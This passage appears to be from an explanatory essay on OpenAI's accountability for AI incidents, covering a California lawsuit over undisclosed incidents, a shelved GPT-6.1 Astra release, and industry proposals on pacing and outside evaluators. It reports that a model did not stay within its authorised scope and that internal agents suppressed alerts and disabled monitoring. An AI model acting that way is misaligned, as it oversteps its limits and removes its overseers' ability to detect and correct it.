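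If California's allegations are true, OpenAI avoided more blame by not disclosing incidents than by how it labelled them, because the public can't blame a company for incidents it hasn't heard of. The state says that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

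There is also some evidence that finding misalignment makes a developer act. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Someone who favours a separate misalignment category would hope for this outcome, since the developer tested for a particular kind of failure, found it and held back the launch, at least for now.

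But OpenAI was already facing official inquiries, so it may have acted partly out of fear of another scandal. It had also begun releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, eight days after publishing its findings on Hugging Face. Shelving a release also doesn't remove the danger of using the model inside the company. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

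### Whether calls for pacing spread the duty

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that the risks would need the attention of the whole industry. It may be right, since one careful developer can't do much about its rivals' agents. But calling on the whole industry doesn't make any particular company responsible for monitoring agents or answering to investigators. It is much easier to check whether OpenAI has kept its August commitments to change its own testing.

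Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have spread the responsibility even further. According to the Los Angeles Times, they wrote that organisations, systems and individuals throughout society could help it withstand AI-driven disruption, and compared this to making driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. The comparison is a reasonable account of who should help prevent future harm. It is less useful as a defence of OpenAI for harm already done, because a carmaker whose test car leaves the track and hits someone is still responsible, however good the roads are.

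Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was more specific in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to accepting the evaluators and that Altman pledged to do the same. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right" without committing his company to any of the proposals.

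In response to the appeal, two named companies therefore promised to take only the step that each could take alone. The two steps that would do most about competition still depend on rivals and governments. It should at least be possible to check the promise after the next serious incident. Evaluators already working inside a company could find out who saw the warnings and why nobody stopped the test, if the company lets them ask and publish the answers.
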